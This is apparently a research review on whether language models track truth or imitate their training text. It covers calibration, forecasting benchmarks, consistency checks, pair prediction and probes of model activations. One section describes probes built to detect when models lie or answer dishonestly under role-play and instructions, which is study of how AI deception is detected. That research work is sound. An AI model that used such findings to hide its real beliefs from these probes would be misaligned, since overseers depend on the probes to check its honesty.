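The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, even though their token probabilities were well calibrated on the same questions, so post-training can't have caused that gap. The base models might have been copying how people express confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suggested, or they might never have learned to turn a token probability into a percentage.

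Post-training then made every calibration measure worse, while average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. A loss of knowledge would be unlikely to raise accuracy, so a change in how the models express confidence is a better explanation.

The stated percentages look especially bad because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the model's confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61, the same as the post-trained average, because only 25% of the options are correct. This scoring method may also explain why stated percentages did worse than token probabilities in this study, whereas some earlier studies of post-trained models found the reverse.

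Several explanations of a bad score therefore remain possible, and the comparisons help to choose between them:

- If token probabilities are well calibrated and stated numbers aren't, the model has information that it doesn't report well.
- If the base model's token probabilities are good and the post-trained model's are bad, one should check the AUROC. If it hasn't fallen, the information is still there and rescaling the probabilities may restore calibration. If it has fallen, post-training may have removed or hidden some of the information.
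- If no measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in either model, the model may have no information about which of its answers are correct. Its answers could still be mostly right, as Claude Fable 5's were in Lee's test, so even this doesn't settle whether they depend on the facts.

These comparisons can show what post-training changed, but not whether the base model's information was about the facts or only about the text.

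## Test designs on which truth-tracking and imitation predict different results

Researchers can separate truth-tracking from imitation by asking a model about misconceptions or by implanting facts in it, but they seldom know how common a misconception is in the model's training text, and implanting a fact requires artificial training. Other designs use a searchable corpus, future events, freshly generated problems or pairs of texts.

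### Two answer keys for the same questions

The developers of the OLMo models publish their training text, so anyone can count how often it gives each answer to a question. A researcher could then score an OLMo model's answers against two keys, one listing the true answers and the other the answers that the training text gives most often. Where the keys differ, a truth-tracking model should match the true answers and an imitator should match the common ones.

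Scoring calibration this way takes more care. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 70% of the relevant texts give the same false answer and 30% give the true one. An imitator's leading answer is always the false one, with 70% confidence. A truth-tracking model has 90% confidence in its leading answers, which are true on 90 questions and are the common false answer on the other ten.

| Scored against | Imitator's accuracy (confidence 70%) | Truth-tracking model's accuracy (confidence 90%) |
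|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 0% | 90% |
| The most common answer | 100% | 10% |
| The answer in a randomly chosen text | 70% | 34% |

The imitator reproduces the corpus exactly, but scoring it against the most common answers makes it look underconfident by 30 points. Its calibration to the text shows only when it is scored against the answer in a randomly chosen text, which is what "accuracy" means in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem.

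A limited search found no study that scores a model trained on natural text against both answer keys. The closest is *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which relates the answers of OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters to how often the people and things in a question appear in Dolma, a searchable training corpus. These counts don't show how often the corpus gives each answer, since a name can appear just as often in texts that get the fact wrong. The study also used post-trained versions of the models, so later training may have influenced their answers.

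*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that models are less likely to classify a statement as false if its estimated frequency is higher, as imitation would predict. However, the analysis was exploratory and relied on elicited frequency estimates. True statements may also be more frequent than false ones, which could explain the result without imitation.

A third study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), uses plausibility instead of frequency. The prompt contains claims that are obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model must then judge surprising truths and common misconceptions, so it will do badly if it has picked up on what sounds true. During pretraining, models moved back and forth between judging by truth and judging by what sounds true, and more training didn't steadily improve their judgment. Plausibility is only a rough substitute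 for frequency, though. One of the surprising truths, that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, often appears in trivia lists, so an imitator could easily have read it more often than its denial.

Researchers have known exactly both the true answers and the answers that imitation would produce only when they used artificial corpora. In Krestnikov's experiments, described earlier, models favored the truth somewhat over random errors, but in most cases they did not favor it over a consistent false rule.

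Even with a searchable corpus, deciding which texts to count is hard. An imitator predicts what will follow a particular prompt, so the texts that resemble the prompt matter most. If 1,000 casual web pages repeat a myth and 200 quiz pages mostly correct it, an imitator might give the true answer to a question worded like a quiz. It would look like a truth-tracker if researchers compared its answer with a count of the whole corpus. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question in several styles and counting the answers separately for each kind of page. They would also have to read the matching pages, because a page that debunks a myth can contain the same words as a page that repeats it.

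### Events after the training cutoff

A model's training text can't include the result of an election held after its developers finished collecting the text. A model that only reproduces text could still estimate how often such events happen, or repeat what people predicted. A truth-tracking model should give probabilities that reflect the circumstances making one outcome more likely than another, so it should predict results better than a forecaster who gives every question the same probability.

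The Brier score has a standard decomposition that makes this comparison precise:

$$\text{BS} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}.$$

REL (reliability) is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so it is 0 for a calibrated forecaster. RES (resolution) measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of questions with different forecasts. UNC (uncertainty) is $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the share of questions whose answer is yes. A forecaster who always states $b$ has a REL and RES of 0 and so scores UNC. To beat that forecaster, a model's RES must exceed its REL.

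Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, ran this comparison with 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They gave six models only the question, with no access to search. The table shows results for markets that resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

| Model | Training cutoff | Brier score | Improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 (estimate) | 0.183 | 0.033 |
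| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 (estimate) | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The paper treats all these markets as falling after the models' training cutoffs, but that is true only for Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models. The other three Claude models' training data could include some of the outcomes. Those models did no better than Opus 4.1, so leaks may not have helped them much, but Opus 4.1 still provides the cleanest evidence. It improves on the base rate's score by about 15%.

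A forecaster can beat the overall base rate without much insight into individual events. Suppose half of the questions are about a kind of event that happens 13% of the time, and the other half are about a kind that happens 50% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these two rates would beat the overall base rate by 0.034 in Brier score. A model could learn such rates from old texts, so a fairer comparison would use a separate base rate for each kind of question.

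Li, Li and Cong also cite a 2025 study by Nel that tested leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate.

### Forecasting tournaments

Systems that can search for current information do much better. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and from databases of things such as stock prices and armed conflicts, and adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41 for a system from the startup Cassi AI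 and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests found no clear difference, but this doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered a different set of questions in mid-2024. It adds that developers now know what the database questions look like and can prepare for them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison. The first objection applies less to the Metaculus Cup, because people and AI systems compete in the same tournament. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the round that ended in September 2026.

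These results show that AI systems can turn current evidence into good probabilities. They are weaker evidence of truth-tracking in the underlying models, because the systems read the news and may combine several models. The rankings reflect both discrimination and calibration.

### Leaks, copied forecasts and base rates

The most direct confound in forecasting tests is a leaked outcome. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often run a backtest, which asks about events that have already happened but that the model supposedly doesn't know about. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this can go wrong:

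- **The question can reveal its answer.** In 2021, one could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 only in 2026 and a yes couldn't have been confirmed yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way.
- **Search engines can return later information.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.
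- **Stated cutoffs are unreliable.** A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in November 2023 after the prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It might have guessed the date, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

*Hindcast* (2026) replays markets using a dated archive that stops the day before each market closes, which reduces the risk that a search reveals the outcome. It also has each model forecast without the archive to measure how much the retrieved documents add. The archive doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training, so the only complete protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

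Copied human forecasts are harder to exclude, because they can be available before the event. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, where a system can look up the current price. ForecastBench supplies the price for its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. A system that only repeated the price would therefore have beaten most of the forecasters.

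One test design rewards a forecaster only for improving on the market price, so copying the market can't produce a profit. The startup FutureSearch has its AI bet where it disagrees with the market, and Hindustan Times reports a gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000. However, a few months of gains could easily be luck.

Base rates can also produce excellent calibration without any knowledge of individual cases. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0098, because 20% of the front-runners win and none of the others do. But the better-informed forecaster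 has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. Calibration after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of truth-tracking unless the model also beats a suitable base rate.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

Consistency checks look for contradictions between a model's forecasts, which can be found immediately even though the forecasts' accuracy may remain unknown for years. A model with a single coherent picture of the world should give consistent probabilities to related questions, whereas an imitator might give each question a plausible probability without accounting for how the questions are related.

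Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. To compare violations of different rules, they calculated how much money a bettor could be certain to make from the model's probabilities, whatever happened. For an event with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

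$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from a total of 100%, but they give a profit of about 0.057 because the chosen betting rule penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Models that contradicted themselves more also tended to be less accurate once the events had resolved. The table gives the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score on two sets of questions.

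| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of this probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to do better at both. Error rates on MMLU also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Conditional probability seems the most informative check. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

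Making a model's forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent in those respects, but not reliably in others, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

More recent models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that the next day's return on a stock would fall in various ranges, with a separate conversation for each question. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two adjoining ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting such inconsistencies varied about a hundredfold across models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with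 a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a stable set of beliefs about the stock.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks. These checks only compare the possible outcomes of a single event, so the results may just mean that the simplest relations are easier to satisfy. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when their questions linked two stocks or several days.

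*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. The paper's own method trains a smaller model to revise related forecasts together after reading the reasoning behind each one. The table shows the change relative to the original forecasts on questions from May to July 2026, where negative numbers are improvements.

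| Method | Brier score | Violations where probabilities must sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical projection onto consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every such contradiction did much less for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. The trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without access to the reasoning. Its training also rewarded accuracy on past events, so the gain can't come from consistency alone. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, an extreme case of consistency without accuracy.

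### Newly generated problems

A program can write a multiplication problem with large random numbers and compute the answer. Almost certainly no training text contains the same problem, so a model that has only stored answers should fail, while one that has learned to multiply should answer correctly, even after one digit of the problem is changed.

However, a model can imitate text without storing answers. If most multiplications in the training text are correct, the best way to predict the text is to learn the correct rule, so a good imitator would also succeed. A test that separates imitation from truth-tracking needs training text that follows a wrong rule, as in Krestnikov's corpora with a consistent false rule.

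The result also depends on which wrong answers the comparison includes. For the longest false rule Krestnikov tested, the correct answer's share was 51.3% against every wrong answer the rule could have produced, but 71.8% against only the one in the corpus. Small models are a further problem because they assign probability to answers absent from their training corpus. When the corpus contained no false rule, the correct answer's share was only 64.1% for a model with 3.5 million parameters, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. A low share therefore doesn't show that a small model favors false answers.

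One could look for the same conflict in ordinary models by using problems that people often solve with the wrong rule. Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because the slower trip takes longer, but many people would say 45. A program can vary the speeds $a$ and $b$ and compute both the true answer, $2ab/(a+b)$, and the tempting one, $(a+b)/2$, which amounts to a two-key test on new problems. It is again hard to know what the training text contains, since textbooks use this problem to teach the correct rule.

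Success on generated problems may not carry over to disputed facts. A model could multiply accurately and still repeat what most historians of one country say about who started a war. If it knows the rule for multiplication, it can work out the answer from the problem itself, but for the war it must rely on what people wrote. Errors about disputed facts are also more likely to be shared, and prediction filters out shared errors less well than scattered ones. A program can supply the answer key for arithmetic, but people have to write the key for a disputed fact and may hold the same false belief.

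### Predicting pairs of texts

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) found a way to tell whether a model is uncertain because its training texts disagree or because it recalls them imperfectly. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. It predicts one answer, then sees that answer and predicts the other. If the model's predictions already match how often each answer occurs, seeing the first answer doesn't help it predict the second. If they don't match, the model can "cheat" by using the first answer to improve its second prediction.

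Suppose a model gives two answers 70% and 30%. If texts are divided in these proportions and the model knows it, two independent texts agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58,$$

and the model should still give the leading answer 70% after seeing it once. If all texts agree but the model doesn't know on which answer, two texts agree with probability 1. Seeing the leading answer should then raise its probability from 70% to 100%.

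In an intermediate case, the model might assign equal probability to 90% of the texts giving the leading answer and to only 50% giving it. The average is again 70%. The chance that two texts both give the leading answer is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.5^2$, or 0.53. Seeing that answer once should therefore raise its probability to 0.53/0.7, or about 76%.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into two measures. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ its probability for $y$ after seeing $y$ once. Then

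$$V = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr], \qquad C = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}.$$

| | Divided texts, known proportions | Proportions of 90% or 50% | Unanimous texts, unknown answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two texts agree | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Leading answer's probability after seeing it once | 70% | 76% | 100% |
| $V$ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| $C$ | 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, the true proportion is 20 points above or below the model's 70%, so the squared gap is 0.04. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, $V$ always equals the expected squared gap between its probability and the true proportion. They also prove the converse, that a model that correctly reports its average error about single answers in this sense must be calibrated on pairs.

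One test of the method used a small language model trained to describe the digits of pi. Its training text contained many true statements about each digit, such as that it is even or has three letters, and covered early digits more often than later ones. When the model described the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below $1-C$, the upper limit that the theory predicts. Keeping only answers with $C$ close to 1 also gave more answers with fewer errors than filtering by the model's probability or by agreement among samples. However, the model wasn't perfectly calibrated on pairs, and $C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

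A model passes this test if it has learned the distribution of answers, whether or not the answers are true. In the pi experiment, all the training statements were true, so matching the text also meant being right. Suppose instead that 95% of texts say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has learned this distribution will assign the false answer a probability of 95% both before and after seeing it in one text, so $V$ is 0 and $C$ is 1. A perfect imitator would get this result on every question, myths included. Johnson and colleagues similarly define a "statistical hallucination" as an answer that the process being imitated would never give, so a myth that people often repeat doesn't count as one.

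A truth-tracking model would pass a pair-prediction test only if it also knew what people write. If it assigned 100% probability to the true answer when asked to predict the texts, its prediction would be wrong. Pair prediction could still help in a two-key test by showing whether the model's uncertainty comes from real disagreement among texts.

The test's main weakness outside the laboratory is that web pages aren't independent. Suppose texts are divided 70 to 30, but half of all pairs consist of a page and a copy of it. After seeing the leading answer, a model should give it a probability of 85% for the next text. $V$ would then be 0.105 even if the model knows the proportions exactly. Showing an answer to an existing assistant isn't an adequate substitute for training on pairs, because the assistant might defer to the answer it sees.

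### The designs compared

| Design | What imitation predicts | What truth-tracking predicts | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answer keys | Where the keys differ, answers follow the common text and confidence matches its share | Answers match the true key | A count of the whole corpus may not reflect the texts most like the prompt |
| Events after the cutoff | Probabilities follow base rates or published human forecasts | Probabilities vary with the circumstances and beat both | Leaked outcomes, copied forecasts and base rates that differ by type of question |
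| Consistency among forecasts | Related forecasts may contradict each other | Related forecasts fit together | False or uninformative forecasts can also fit together |
| Newly generated problems | Answers follow the rule that the text commonly uses | Answers are correct even where the common rule is wrong | The common rule is usually the correct one |
| Pair prediction | A perfect imitator doesn't change its forecast after seeing one text | The same, if the model also knows what people write | Texts copied from one another |

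## Whether a model's internal states can settle the question

These designs all test a model's outputs, and on most questions truth-tracking and imitation produce the same output. A model might compute the true answer but give a false one that is more likely to come next, as the small arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues seemed to do when the speaker was untruthful. Researchers therefore search a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

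Researchers usually test whether a model's internal states track truth by training a probe on its activations for statements people have labeled true or false. But the probe learns to predict the labels, so if the labelers share a mistake, the probe may learn it too.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They hoped that few other things a model represents have this property. The method has five steps:

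1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Find a direction in the activations that turns each text $x$ into a probability $p(x)$ of being true, by minimizing the loss below.
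5. Answer "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\bigl[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The minimum keeps the probe from giving 50% to both versions of every question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, even if the wrong answer gets the 1.

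CCS therefore tests logical consistency, using activations instead of answers. Swapping true and false leaves its loss unchanged, so the method can't identify which of its two groups contains the true answers. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When prompts for a model called UnifiedQA began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations thus contained information that its answers no longer reflected. Such prompts didn't mislead most of the other models. But the questions concerned things like the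 topic of a text or the sentiment of a review, so the result doesn't show that CCS would classify a popular myth correctly.

### Other features that satisfy the constraint

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the later study of semantic entropy.) Take any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set

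$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the question. The loss is then exactly zero. The feature could be whether most people would answer yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and whether training finds one depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at judging the reviews' sentiment, and many of its 50 training runs identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probe may have found a representation of Alice's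 beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

That explanation doesn't work for their next experiment, where the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified. It only showed her classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the answer Alice would give. They were mostly right about other topics, so they hadn't simply failed.

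The researchers also tested the probes on TruthfulQA. Telling Chinchilla to take the questions literally and avoid common myths made the probes more accurate, although other models showed no clear pattern. That instruction shouldn't matter if a probe reads the model's knowledge directly.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to keep the probe from picking up prominent but irrelevant features. This could help with "Banana" and "Shed", but common belief is harder to exclude, because people who accept a myth usually reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make this point and argue that checking more of the laws of probability wouldn't isolate truth either. Coherence still has some use as a minimum requirement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe with incoherent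 verdicts has failed to reveal what a model believes.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on simple facts and their negations, using Meta's LLaMA 30B. One probe had a loss of 0.003 but was right only 56.8% of the time. It gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

Probes trained with labels had a different problem. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trained probes almost entirely on affirmative statements, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of probes on the model's fourth-from-last layer.

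| Test statements | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Negated | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Negated, after training that included negations from the other subject | 56.8% | 62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so 37.3% accuracy is worse than guessing. A probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would be expected to do this badly, because words that belong together are a sign that an affirmative sentence is true but that a negated one is false. A model could easily learn which words belong together by predicting text.

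Later work suggests that better training can fix much of this. In the science test, negations made up only about 3% of the training statements. *Truth is universal* responds to such failures with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the layer matters too. In early layers, the most informative direction gives reversed results when a sentence contains a negation. By the middle layers, the most informative direction works with or without negation. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, though, so a poor choice of layer is probably not the main reason for their result.

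### True statements and likely text

A probe could also respond to how probable a text is. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this by training probes on 10,000 texts that made no factual claims. Each text ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and the probes learned to tell the two apart. If truth probes only detect likely text, these probes should also distinguish true statements from false ones.

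Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text identified true statements only where truth and likelihood coincide. On statements about the meanings of Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave the statement, and the probes were accurate. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.89, because a model assigns a high probability to a word's real meaning even after "does not mean". On data with negative correlations like this, the probes did worse than chance. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words in the two larger models. The models' activations therefore carry information about truth that isn't just the likelihood of the text.

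Marks and Tegmark then changed the activations to test whether the model uses this information. They shifted the activations for a false statement along the probe's direction and checked whether the model labeled the statement true. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated the statement like a true one. In Llama 2 13B, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, but the direction for likely text scored 0.70. They couldn't fully explain why the likelihood direction worked so well. They tested these changes only on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood almost coincide, so the intervention separates truth from likelihood less well than the classification test does.

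Neither experiment separates truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements, like the first three in this table.

| Statement | True | Likely ending | Commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | Yes | Yes |

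Only the last statement distinguishes a probe for truth from a probe for common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann add that errors in the labels could favor the probe for common belief. One statement that Azaria and Mitchell labeled true was that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. If 3% of the labels were popular mistakes, a perfect probe for common belief would score 100% and a perfect probe for truth would score 97%.

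### When a probe and the output disagree

Probes are often more accurate than the same model's answers, and some researchers have concluded that models "know" more than their answers show. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this in two old base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the output of a probe trained on labeled answers.

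| Questions | GPT2-XL's output | Probe | GPT-J's output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The probe often assigned low confidence where the output assigned high confidence to a wrong answer. A probe that assigns 55% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 55 right will score better than an output that assigns 90% and gets 45 right, but the probe still gets nearly half the answers wrong.

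The best evidence for hidden knowledge would be cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. These were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. The outputs on CREAK were close to guessing. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format per experiment, and they think a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK result.

Sometimes the output was more accurate than the probe. In four of the six cases, a weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone, reaching 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ. The output and the probe therefore each contained some information that the other lacked.

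The comparison was also uneven, because the probes were trained on many labeled examples and the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ. So a probe's good calibration isn't necessarily the model's own, since the probe may have learned from the labels how often a certain kind of answer is right, as a model does when developers train it to state its confidence. Probes can still detect information that doesn't show up in a model's outputs, as they did with self-consistent errors.

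### Role-play and obedience

Researchers still disagree about whether truth probes transfer to new material. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalize well. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models and found that common methods gave no reliable direction that transferred, and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

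The answer may depend on what else varies along with truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same role-play prompt, and checked whether probes ranked the true answer higher. Three further tests set truth against something else:

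- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer is "[11]" and the right one is "(13)".

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the researchers' new probe and five of the nine earlier probe variants. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

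| Training data | Role-play | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, bare text | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, chat format | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
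| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many probes had apparently learned to recognize obedience, which usually goes with truth in an assistant's replies. The new probe's perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training data to break these associations. Its role-play score is more impressive because it shows that a model speaking as a flat-earther still carries information about the answer it would normally give. But there are probably other confounds. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the three tests but only 0.17 on role-play.

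The study deliberately leaves out questions that the ordinary assistant gets wrong. It therefore never tests the probes on falsehoods that the model normally repeats, so a probe for what the model usually says could pass every test.

### Probes that follow the model's beliefs

Some evidence suggests that probes detect what a model has come to accept, which may be false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers this as one reason probes trained on true and false statements do less well on a model's own answers. The probes' scores still helped predict when a model would retract an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers in a conversation and left it unchanged while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept, although the facts hadn't changed. Probes also mostly classified as true the false facts that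 Slocum and colleagues implanted.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is the closest recent test of common belief. It had models play Darwin and 14 other historical characters, and compared false claims that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false claims on similar topics that those people would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a probe that detects only truth should not distinguish between them.

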